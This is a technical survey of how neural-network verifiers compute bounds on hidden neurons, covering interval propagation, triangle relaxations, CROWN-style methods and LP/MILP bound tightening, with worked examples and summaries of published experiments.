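# Layer-by-layer polytope bounds for hidden neurons in neural-network verification, and when they are worth computing

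## Why a verifier needs bounds on hidden neurons

Neural-network verification is a branch of formal methods. A verifier tries to prove that a trained network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. The region contains infinitely many inputs, whereas ordinary testing checks the network's answers on a finite set. Researchers have applied such proofs to image classifiers, whose label should stay the same when every pixel changes slightly, and to neural controllers for aircraft and robots.

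The hidden neurons, which sit between the input and the output, each apply a nonlinear function that a verifier replaces with a simpler shape that contains it. The size of the shape depends on how far the neuron's value can range, so a verifier needs proven lower and upper limits on each hidden neuron before it can prove much about the output. These limits are the hidden-layer bounds, which much of the literature calls intermediate bounds. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) treat them as a main factor in how precise the whole analysis can be.

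### The network and the query

A feedforward network sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Write x for the input vector and set a⁽⁰⁾ = x. For k = 1, …, L, hidden layer k computes

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and the bias vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ are constants that come from training. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), and it acts on each entry of the vector separately. The i-th entry of z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the pre-activation of neuron i in layer k, and the i-th entry of a⁽ᵏ⁾ is its post-activation. A final affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the last hidden layer into the output y = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾a⁽ᴸ⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾. Smooth activation functions such as tanh also occur, but ReLU is the usual case in verification research.

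Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, define the general query as whether every input in one set produces an output in another set, given by a finite list of linear inequalities. A verifier can check the inequalities one at a time, so it is enough to ask whether a single number f(x) = cᵀy + d, where y is the network's output for x, is positive for every x in the input region X. For an image classifier, X is often the box of images that differ from a given image by at most ε in each pixel, and f is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If f is positive on all of X, no image in X receives the rival label.

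A verifier can answer the query by finding the minimum of f over X and checking its sign. This optimization problem is NP-hard, and exact solvers can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) reported in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours to analyse one input of a network with only 300 neurons.

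Most verifiers therefore begin with something easier, a number that provably lies below the true minimum. If this lower bound is positive, the property holds. A bound or method is sound if it never excludes a value that the network can reach, and a sound verifier never returns "verified" for a false property. When the lower bound is negative, however, the property may still be true, and the answer is "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classes the fast bounding methods as sound but incomplete for this reason. A complete method, given enough time, settles every query exactly, with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. (Soundness here is a property of the mathematics. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines how floating-point arithmetic can break it in deployed networks.)

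Practical tools combine the two. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of steps in one leading verifier, which first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single incomplete bounding pass, and only then starts the computationally intensive complete search. The bounding pass is useful even when it proves nothing, because the complete search can start from the hidden-layer bounds it computed.

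### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong when hidden-layer bounds are loose. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer has two neurons, with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so that

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The next neuron has pre-activation z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5, so it can switch on only if a₁ + a₂ can exceed 2.5.

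The exact range of a₁ + a₂ is easy to find here because the sum is a convex function of the inputs, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. The two neurons have values 2 and 0 at (1, 1), 0 and 2 at (1, −1), and are both zero at the two corners with x₁ = −1. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the true minimum is 0. So z₃ always lies between −2.5 and −0.5, the third neuron always outputs zero, and a verifier could delete it without changing the network's output on this box.

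Checking corners does not scale, because a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs and its box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Once later layers contain negative weights, the function is also no longer convex, so its maximum may not be at a corner. A verifier needs an upper bound on a₁ + a₂ that takes less computation, and in this example any bound below 2.5 is good enough.

### Intervals, and what they leave out

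The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a separate interval for each neuron through the network. Suppose that the post-activations of one layer lie between the vectors l′ and u′. Split the next weight matrix into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The next pre-activations then lie between

l = W⁺l′ + W⁻u′ + b and u = W⁺u′ + W⁻l′ + b.

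The procedure splits the weights by sign because a negative weight gives its smallest product when the input is largest. ReLU is nondecreasing, so if the pre-activations lie between l and u, the post-activations lie between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The procedure then uses these as the input bounds for the next layer. This takes about as much computation in total as running the network twice.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ each range over exactly [−2, 2], so both post-activations range over [0, 2] and IBP bounds their sum by 4. A sum of 4 would require x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2 at the same time, which means x₁ = 2, but the input region only allows x₁ up to 1. The bound is loose because the two intervals, though each is exact, together allow combinations of values that no input produces.

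*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains two causes of this kind of error that interval analysts distinguish, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect. The dependency problem arises when the same quantity occurs twice in an expression. For x in [0, 1], for example, interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] for x − x, though the answer is always 0. The wrapping effect arises when a box has to enclose a set that is not a box. The small network has both problems. Its two neurons share their inputs, and the pairs (z₁, z₂) that can occur form a diamond, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, with half the area of the square that IBP puts around it.

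A somewhat larger example shows the error building up over two layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. An exact solver finds that the output ranges over [−33, 18.89], while IBP returns [−56, 32]. To reach −56, the first neuron of the second layer must be at its maximum of 28 while the second neuron is at 0. The first condition requires a particular neuron in the previous layer to be 7, but the second requires that same neuron to be 0.

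The error can grow exponentially with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a chain of random rotations (orthogonal maps, which preserve all distances) in n dimensions, starting from the box with sides [−1, 1]. A tight box around the final set has sides about √(2n/π) times as long as the original, however many rotations the chain contains. IBP fits a new box after every rotation, so its box grows by that factor each time, or by about (√(2n/π))ᵏ after k rotations. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP box is about 32,000 times its original width, while the tight box is only about 8 times as wide. The theorem covers only networks without activation functions, and ReLU changes the growth by cutting off negative values. If anything, this restriction makes the result worse for IBP, because a purely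 linear network should be the easy case.

IBP is still useful in certified training, which aims to produce networks that are easy to verify. Krukowski and colleagues point out that training against IBP bounds has produced some of the best results in this area. Such training shapes the weights so that the boxes stay small. In a network trained the ordinary way, the boxes generally grow too large for a verifier to prove anything.

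An obvious remedy is to carry expressions in the inputs through the network and convert them to numbers only at the end. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) makes an early case for this approach. Krukowski and colleagues illustrate it by adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic evaluates the two expressions separately and returns [−5, 9]. If the expressions are added first, x and y cancel, leaving 2 + z, which has range [1, 3]. This approach handles affine layers without difficulty because a sum of linear expressions is also linear. ReLUs are harder to handle, and they are why symbolic methods also need hidden-layer bounds.

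### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. Over this interval the graph of the ReLU has a kink: it is flat from l to 0 and rises with slope 1 from 0 to u. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe it:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. A relaxation is a larger set, usually convex, that contains the network's true behaviour and is easier to optimize over. The first two inequalities are the same for every neuron. The third gives the upper side, which runs through (l, 0) and (u, u), so the hidden-layer bounds determine it.

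The area of the triangle is |l|u/2. At z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0, the triangle allows outputs as large as |l|u/(u − l). This maximum is 1 for bounds of [−2, 2] and 0.5 for bounds of [−1, 1]. Halving both bounds halves the maximum and cuts the area to a quarter.

When the interval does not straddle zero, the triangle collapses to a line segment. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and a = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and a = z. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly. A neuron whose bounds satisfy l < 0 < u is unstable. Stability therefore depends on the bounds as well as the network, since a neuron whose input never changes sign still counts as unstable until the bounds are tight enough to prove it.

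*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) describes how to remove stable neurons from the problem. For an inactive neuron i in layer k, the verifier deletes row i of W⁽ᵏ⁾, entry i of b⁽ᵏ⁾ and column i of W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. For an active neuron, it replaces the ReLU with the identity, which leaves only linear arithmetic. Only the unstable neurons then need a relaxation. This saves computing time and avoids the error that would come from relaxing neurons whose state is already certain.

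Any sound method can supply the bounds that define a triangle. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, states explicitly that these can be IBP bounds or bounds from an earlier pass of a better method. However, a later step cannot undo a poor choice of bounds if it keeps the same triangles. The bounds on layer k fix that layer's triangles, which limit how tight the bounds on layer k + 1 can be, and those bounds fix the next set of triangles.

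### Linear bound propagation, step by step

Linear bound propagation combines the triangle relaxation with carrying expressions through the network. It bounds each neuron from below and above by linear functions of the network's input. The best-known versions are CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, and DeepPoly, which works in much the same way.

The first step is to enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line is a = αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the triangle's two lower sides. Stable neurons don't need these lines.

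Next, the method substitutes backwards. To find an upper bound on a neuron in layer k + 1, it starts from that neuron's exact formula in terms of the post-activations of layer k. It replaces each post-activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. (For a lower bound, it swaps the two.) The result is a linear expression in the pre-activations of layer k. Substituting z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and collecting terms gives an expression in the post-activations of layer k − 1. The method repeats these steps until only the inputs remain.

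The last step finds the maximum of the final linear expression over the input box. The maximum occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound, so computing it takes one pass over the coefficients.

For the two-neuron example, both first-layer intervals are [−2, 2], and the upper lines are a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Both post-activations enter z₃ with coefficient +1, so the upper lines are the right ones to use:

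a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen in interval arithmetic, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. No method that relies on these two triangles alone can do better. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations equal 1, and each triangle allows a post-activation of 1.5 where the network produces 1, so the relaxation attains 3. Since 3 is still above 2.5, the third neuron looks unstable under both methods, although it is always inactive.

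The table follows that mistake one step further, to the third neuron's own triangle and output.

| Bounds in use | Upper bound on a₁ + a₂ | Range of z₃ | Area of the third neuron's triangle | Largest a₃ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | [−2.5, 1.5] | 1.875 | 1.5 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | [−2.5, 0.5] | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Exact | 2 | [−2.5, −0.5] | none, since the neuron is stable | 0 |

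Suppose that the network's output is 0.4 − a₃ and the query is whether it stays positive. It does, because the output always equals 0.4. But IBP gives a lower bound of −1.1 and the triangle relaxation gives −0.1, so both return "unknown". A loose range for a hidden neuron also loosens the relaxation built from it. If a verifier takes the range of z₃ from IBP and uses triangles for everything else, the third neuron's upper line becomes a₃ ≤ 0.375(a₁ + a₂). Even with the better bound of 3 on a₁ + a₂, this allows a₃ to reach 1.125, more than twice the maximum when the range of z₃ also comes from triangles.

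To avoid this, CROWN computes the hidden-layer bounds by the same backward substitution. It treats each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output, starting with the first layer, so that every ReLU already has its lines when a later layer needs them. The first layer's bounds are no tighter than IBP's, since an affine function of independent inputs contains no dependency. From the second layer on, they can be much tighter. The work for each layer grows with the number of layers before it, and for m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(m²n³) operations. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. The operations are mostly matrix products, which suit graphics processors (GPUs) well, and Li and colleagues compare the work in one backward pass to that in an ordinary gradient computation.

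### Optimizing the slopes

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely. Fast-Lin, CROWN's immediate predecessor, gave it the same slope as the upper line. CROWN sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. DeepPoly uses the same criterion. By changing only this slope, Zhang and colleagues certified perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could on large image classifiers, usually in less than twice the running time.

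However, a small area is only a proxy for a good bound. In the two-neuron example, u = |l| = 2, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1 for both neurons. The lower bound on the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Plain IBP gives 0, the exact minimum. For general slopes α₁ and α₂, the lower bound is −2 times the larger slope, so the best choice is zero for both. The best slopes would be different for a different objective, so no fixed rule can be right for all objectives.

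*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced alpha-CROWN, which treats the slopes as parameters to optimize. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the algorithm compactly. It starts with IBP intervals for all layers and some initial slopes. In each iteration, it goes through the layers in order, substituting backwards from each one and updating the intervals. It then moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the lower bound on the output, and resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. Each iteration requires a full set of backward passes. Every slope in that range gives a valid line, so the bound is sound after any number of iterations, and the user can stop whenever the improvement no longer seems worth the time.

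In the example, alpha-CROWN would tighten the lower bound from −2 to 0. It would leave the upper bound at 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines, which have no slope to adjust.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, explain in general terms why the error persists. They distinguish functional loss, which comes from using poor lines over a given set of pre-activations, from geometric loss, which comes from using too large a set. They show that alpha-CROWN's lines have no functional loss over a box, because with the best slopes, the minimum of the linear bound over the box equals the minimum of the ReLU expression. All the remaining error is geometric. In the example, the lines have to hold over the whole square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], including the corner (2, 2), where a₁ + a₂ would be 4. But the inputs can only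 reach the diamond inside the square, where the sum never exceeds 2.

How loosely a box fits the reachable set depends on the set's shape and number of dimensions. Chiu and colleagues note that when the set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, that is a factor of 32. Better lines cannot remove this looseness, so a tighter method must describe the reachable set more accurately. Several tools from optimization can do this.

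### Polytopes, optimization programs and branch and bound

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A box is a polytope whose inequalities each involve a single neuron, and adding inequalities that involve several neurons cuts off corners that no input can reach. In the example, the reachable pairs (a₁, a₂) form exactly the polytope a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, and a verifier that carried the third inequality forward would immediately prove that z₃ is negative. Khalife and colleagues fix the left-hand side of each inequality in advance, which sets the direction of a facet (a flat face of the polytope), then compute the smallest right-hand side they can prove.

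A linear program (LP) optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and standard solvers reliably find its exact optimum. If we replace every ReLU in a network with its triangle relaxation, finding the relaxed network's lowest output is an LP. Linear bound propagation can be seen as a fast way to get sound bounds from the same triangles without calling a solver.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also allows variables that must be whole numbers. It can represent the network exactly by using a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU to indicate whether it is on or off. The worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables, which is another reason to prove as many neurons stable as possible before solving.

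A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex optimization problem in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalue. The matrix can hold products of neuron values, so an SDP can use quadratic constraints, such as a(z − a) ≥ 0, which every ReLU satisfies. It can also capture relations between neurons that separate triangles do not. For the two-neuron example, a basic SDP relaxation bounds the sum by 1 + √2 (about 2.41), which is just enough to prove the third neuron inactive. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Chiu and colleagues call SDP methods computationally prohibitive for networks of more than 10,000 neurons, whereas linear bound propagation scales to networks with millions. They add that an SDP for a deep network needs tight hidden-layer bounds to be effective, and that obtaining those bounds with the same SDP usually takes too much computation.

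Branch and bound achieves completeness by splitting a query into subproblems, bounding each one, and splitting again wherever the bound is inconclusive. A verifier can split the input region or split on the sign of an unstable neuron's pre-activation. These splits form a tree whose root is the original query. Three subproblems are enough to verify the example. If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0 and the sum is at most 2. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the sum equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the sum equals a₁. With hundreds of unstable neurons the tree can grow exponentially, but the verifier never has to split on a neuron that the root's hidden-layer bounds prove stable.

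## Tightening each neuron's bounds with linear and integer programs

Linear bound propagation computes hidden-layer bounds by substitution, without a solver. A verifier with more time can instead choose constraints that describe the earlier layers and use a solver to find each hidden neuron's smallest and largest pre-activation under them. This method, called optimization-based bound tightening, gives the tightest interval those constraints permit, but it requires two solver runs per neuron. General-purpose global optimization solvers also use it to shrink the ranges of their variables.

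### The procedure

The verifier starts with bounds that are quick to compute, usually from IBP, and works forward from the input. The first hidden layer needs no solver because interval arithmetic is already exact there. For a later layer k, the verifier writes down the input box, the affine equations of layers 1 to k, and constraints that describe each ReLU in layers 1 to k − 1. It replaces the objective of the original query with the pre-activation of one neuron in layer k, as Zhou and colleagues describe. Minimizing and maximizing this objective give the neuron's lower and upper bounds. After bounding every neuron in the layer, the verifier uses the new bounds to write the ReLU constraints of layer k and moves on to layer k + 1.

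For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z in [l, u], the usual exact constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0. The bounds l and u appear as what are known in optimization as big-M coefficients. Any valid bounds make the encoding correct, but loose bounds make it slow to solve.

With every δ restricted to 0 or 1, each program is a MILP, and solving it to optimality gives the neuron's true range. The LP version lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. For a given z, a is then largest where the two upper limits meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper side of the triangle from the previous section. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove directly that the two descriptions are equivalent in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*.

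In the two-neuron example, the LP therefore gives an upper bound of 3 on a₁ + a₂, the same as the triangles gave. The MILP gives 2, the true maximum, and proves the third neuron inactive. If only one of the two δ variables is binary, the bound stays at 3. At the input (1, 1), the first neuron is at the end of its range, where its triangle is already exact, but the second neuron's triangle still allows an output of 1 instead of 0.

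The agreement between the LP and linear bound propagation is expected because, as Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) note in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, LP tightening in layer order gives the tightest bounds that IBP, CROWN and alpha-CROWN can achieve. An earlier experiment called LP-ALL measured this limit at scale. Alpha-CROWN can reach the limit in principle, and adding binary variables is one way to get tighter bounds.

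### Parallel neurons, sequential layers and interrupted solvers

The programs for layer k use only the bounds of layers 1 to k − 1, so a verifier can solve the whole layer in parallel. It has to solve the layers one after another, because the constraints for layer k + 1 contain the new bounds for layer k as coefficients. A verifier could start a layer early with the old IBP bounds instead, and the results would be sound but looser. Liao and colleagues measured this loss of tightness on an image classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. They bounded the third layer twice, once with LP bounds on the second layer and once with tighter bounds from integer programs, and the tighter second-layer bounds gave clearly narrower intervals in the third.

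Some of these programs will run out of time. While maximizing z, a MILP solver keeps the value of the best solution found so far and a dual bound, which it has proved no solution can exceed. The true maximum lies between the two. The best solution's value is not a safe upper bound, since an unexplored input may give a larger z. The dual bound is safe at every moment, and stopping early only leaves it looser than it could have been. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, therefore use the dual bound after a time-out, or a bound that is quick to compute in the rare cases where the solver reports no dual bound.

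A similar guarantee holds without binary variables. Dvijotham and colleagues move the network's equations into the objective, each multiplied by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. Every actual run of the network satisfies the equations, which makes the added terms zero, so the maximum of the new objective cannot fall below the true maximum. Any choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid upper bound. The solver is used only to find multipliers that make the bound small, and for ReLU networks the best choice gives the same value as the LP.

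### How much work this takes

*Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) counts two LPs per neuron. A network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each therefore needs 2,000 LPs, or 1,800 if the verifier skips the first layer. The LPs also grow with depth, because those for the tenth layer contain the constraints of all nine layers before it.

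An LP of this kind takes polynomial time. A MILP with K binary variables can require solving 2ᴷ LPs in the worst case, and in the tenth layer K can be as large as 900. Solvers usually need far fewer, but the MILP still takes much longer than the LP. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much tighter the MILP bounds are and whether they make the final query easier.

### LP bounds against MILP bounds

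To study both questions, Badilla and colleagues trained 96 classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one for each combination of four architectures, two types of regularization (a penalty on large weights during training), three penalty strengths and four thresholds for deleting small weights after training. They then computed "strong" bounds for every neuron with MILPs and "weak" bounds with LPs, allowing up to an hour per bound.

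They also computed "naive" bounds, which are cruder than IBP and use a single number for a whole layer. That number is the largest absolute row sum of the weight matrix times the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest absolute bias. For the third neuron of the two-neuron example, this gives [−6.5, 6.5], while IBP gives [−2.5, 1.5]. The results for naive bounds therefore understate what a verifier could get from interval arithmetic.

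The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds in most networks. The worst case was an LP bound twice as large as its MILP counterpart, in a network of ten layers with 100 neurons each. The relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected, since each layer's relaxation builds on the errors of the last. The LPs took much less time, and their running time varied less with the regularization and the deletion of small weights.

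Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in actual verification problems. They took one network of each architecture and one image of each digit, and asked Gurobi, a commercial solver, to look for a nearby image that the network would classify differently. MILP bounds led to the most problems solved to proven optimality, followed by LP bounds and then naive bounds. But when they counted every run that came within 1% of the optimum, LP bounds did better overall. In a wide network with two layers of 800 neurons, they beat the MILP bounds despite taking far less time to compute. Naive bounds were good enough in the shallow networks, and MILP bounds helped most in the deepest ones. (With only ten problems per architecture, small differences between the methods should not carry much weight.)

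Based on this pattern, Badilla and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with naive bounds in the first layers, LP bounds in the middle and MILP bounds, the slowest to compute, in the deepest layers, where the LP gap is largest. They did not test this hybrid, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The deepest layers have the largest MILPs, which are the most likely to time out, and errors in early layers spread to every later one, as the experiment by Liao and colleagues shows. A version of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN did the reverse, using full MILPs for the first neurons and leaving the rest to branch and bound, but Liao and colleagues report that this only worked for networks of up to about 2,000 ReLUs. Any such hybrid should at least replace the naive bounds with IBP, which takes almost no time.

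Badilla and colleagues did not include the tightening time when they measured verification time, because its importance depends on how often a user solves the resulting model. This is reasonable for a network embedded in a planning model that a company solves every day over the same input range. But a robustness query about a new image has a new input box, so the bounds must be tightened again for that box. The results therefore show how useful the bounds are once computed, but not whether tightening saves time overall.

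### The study of 1,080 networks

In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on a different task, finding the minimum of each network's output within 300 seconds, first with IBP bounds and then with LP-tightened ones. Their 1,080 networks approximate three standard test functions of two variables and have one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Two thirds of the networks use a clipped ReLU, whose output cannot exceed a fixed value. Plate and colleagues left out MILP tightening because, in their view, the effort of computing MILP bounds quickly exceeds the effort they save later.

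LP tightening cut the average distance between lower and upper bounds to 0.54 of its original value (a geometric mean over the networks) and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved both with and without tightening, solving time fell to 0.57 of the original, also a geometric mean. But the number of problems solved within the limit only rose from 911 to 912.

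Plate and colleagues do not state whether the solving times include the LPs, so it is safest to read 0.57 as describing the final solve alone. At that ratio, a problem that takes 300 seconds without tightening would take 171 seconds with it, not counting the LPs. A network with ten layers of 50 neurons needs 900 LPs after the first layer, so if they run one after another, tightening saves time overall only if each takes less than about 0.14 seconds. For a problem that Gurobi solves in ten seconds, each LP would have to take less than five milliseconds.

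The same study shows that interval width can be a misleading measure of progress. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these factors to make the weights small, which reduced the average width to 0.39 of its original value, a larger reduction than LP tightening achieved. But solving time fell only to 0.94 of its original value, and the share of stable neurons did not change. Rescaling a neuron also rescales its triangle, so the relaxation rules out nothing new. Widths are therefore much more informative for comparing methods on the same network than for comparing different networks.

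Training had a far greater effect than tightening the bounds. Gurobi solved 352 of 360 problems on networks trained with a moderate penalty on the absolute size of the weights, compared with 151 on the corresponding networks trained without one. Only someone who controls the training can add this penalty, though, and a verifier usually receives a finished network.

### Windows of layers

If full MILPs take too long in deep layers, each MILP can cover fewer layers. Zhao and colleagues call their version rolling-horizon decomposition. To bound a neuron in layer t with a horizon of H, the verifier includes only the last H affine layers and the ReLUs between them, and replaces everything earlier with the stored box around layer t − H. With H = 2, the first window runs from the input to layer 2, and the next from layer 1 to layer 3. The resulting bounds are sound because the box contains every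 value that layer t − H can produce.

A window loses the relation between the neurons at its starting edge. In the two-neuron example, a window that started after the first hidden layer would constrain a₁ and a₂ only to lie in [0, 2] each, and would return the IBP bound of 4. A horizon of one layer is always equivalent to IBP. Extending the horizon by a layer recovers more of the dependencies but adds another layer of binary variables to every program.

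Zhao and colleagues also stop a program early once it proves the neuron stable, which happens when the upper bound falls to zero during maximization or the lower bound rises above zero during minimization. All other programs stop after 30 seconds, since many bounds barely improved after that. With 512 processor threads and 256 neurons per layer, each program had two threads, and a layer took at most a minute.

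Zhao and colleagues tested five methods of computing bounds on MNIST networks from the annual verification competition VNN-COMP. They used horizons of two, three and five for networks of three, five and seven layers, respectively. They passed each set of bounds to the same MILP formulation of the query and allowed 20 minutes in total, which here includes the time spent tightening. The table gives averages over 85 queries, except for the number of queries settled.

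| Source of hidden-layer bounds | Stable neurons (of 756) | Width of bounds | Queries settled | Tightening time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 122 | 2,028 | 37 | 3.5 | 712 |
| CROWN | 454 | 96 | 62 | 3.5 | 349 |
| alpha-CROWN | 487 | 54 | 61 | 4.9 | 346 |
| MILP over all earlier layers | 654 | 12.9 | 79 | 121 | 202 |
| MILP with rolling horizon | 654 | 12.4 | 80 | 90 | 155 |

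On these queries, MILP tightening cut the total time by more than half compared with alpha-CROWN. The tightening took much longer, but it left only about 102 unstable neurons instead of 269, and the final solve was much shorter. With a short time limit, however, the fast methods settled more queries because MILP tightening had not finished.

The rolling horizon has a smaller advantage over full-depth MILPs, solving one more query in 23% less time. It also produced slightly narrower bounds, because under a 30-second limit the larger full-depth programs often stop further from their optimum. With unlimited time its bounds could not be narrower, since the full-depth program contains every constraint of the window and more. The full-depth bounds still gave a tighter LP relaxation of the final query, with an average lower bound of −0.64, compared with −24.8 for the rolling horizon and −578 for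 alpha-CROWN.

The horizon also has to be long enough. On one difficult query, the rolling-horizon method proved no neurons stable in the third and fourth ReLU layers with a horizon of two, but with a horizon of three it proved nearly as many stable as the full-depth method did. The rolling horizon settled this query within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had managed.

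These are elapsed times on a large machine. Ninety seconds on 512 threads is up to about 13 hours of work for a single thread, whereas alpha-CROWN needed one GPU for five seconds. The trade-off would be different on an ordinary workstation.

### A few binary variables in each program

Liao and colleagues limit the computation differently. Their programs keep all the earlier layers but use binary variables for only a few ReLUs, chosen separately for each neuron they bound, and triangle relaxations for the rest. A program with K binary variables requires solving at most 2ᴷ LPs, however large the network is.

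The difficulty is choosing which ReLUs to treat exactly. Liao and colleagues first solve the plain LP for the target neuron and compare its solution with the real network. If an earlier neuron's post-activation in the solution equals the correct ReLU value, treating that neuron exactly would not change the solution. If the triangle's slack lets the value exceed the correct one, they follow the weights forward to estimate how much the excess raises the target. They prove that this score is never smaller than the improvement from treating that one neuron exactly, so a neuron with a score of zero can keep its triangle. A positive score doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the two-neuron example, the LP may return the input (1, 0), where both neurons exceed their true values by 0.5 and so both have a score of 0.5, but treating either one alone exactly leaves the bound at 3.

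In a test on one image and a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, this choice used 4 binary variables to match the accuracy that an earlier rule, based on weights and interval widths, reached with 24. In a separate test on one output neuron, the partial MILPs gave better bounds than a full MILP at every time limit tried, up to 2,000 seconds. The full MILP is more accurate in principle, but the solver never came close to finishing it.

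Liao and colleagues use the method only on queries that alpha-beta-CROWN fails to settle in a short first attempt. On six networks not trained to be easy to verify, this left 8% to 15% of images undecided, compared with 20% to 58% for alpha-beta-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The comparison suggests that solving many small programs, one or two per hidden neuron, can be a better use of time than one large search over the output, at least when the search tree has become too large for extra time to help.

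### Pruning the network first

A third way to reduce the work is to prune the network before computing any bounds, deleting weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the output. Deleting a neuron removes two programs from the tightening procedure and possibly a binary variable from every program for later layers.

Lastrucci and colleagues prove that pruning also improves the bounds from which the procedure starts. In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's pre-activation interval is the sum of the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Setting a weight to zero removes a term from this sum, and a ReLU never makes an interval wider, so pruning cannot widen any interval in the network. The proof does not cover retraining the remaining weights afterwards, which is common practice and could widen the intervals again. In the experiments, however,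 the intervals still narrowed as pruning increased.

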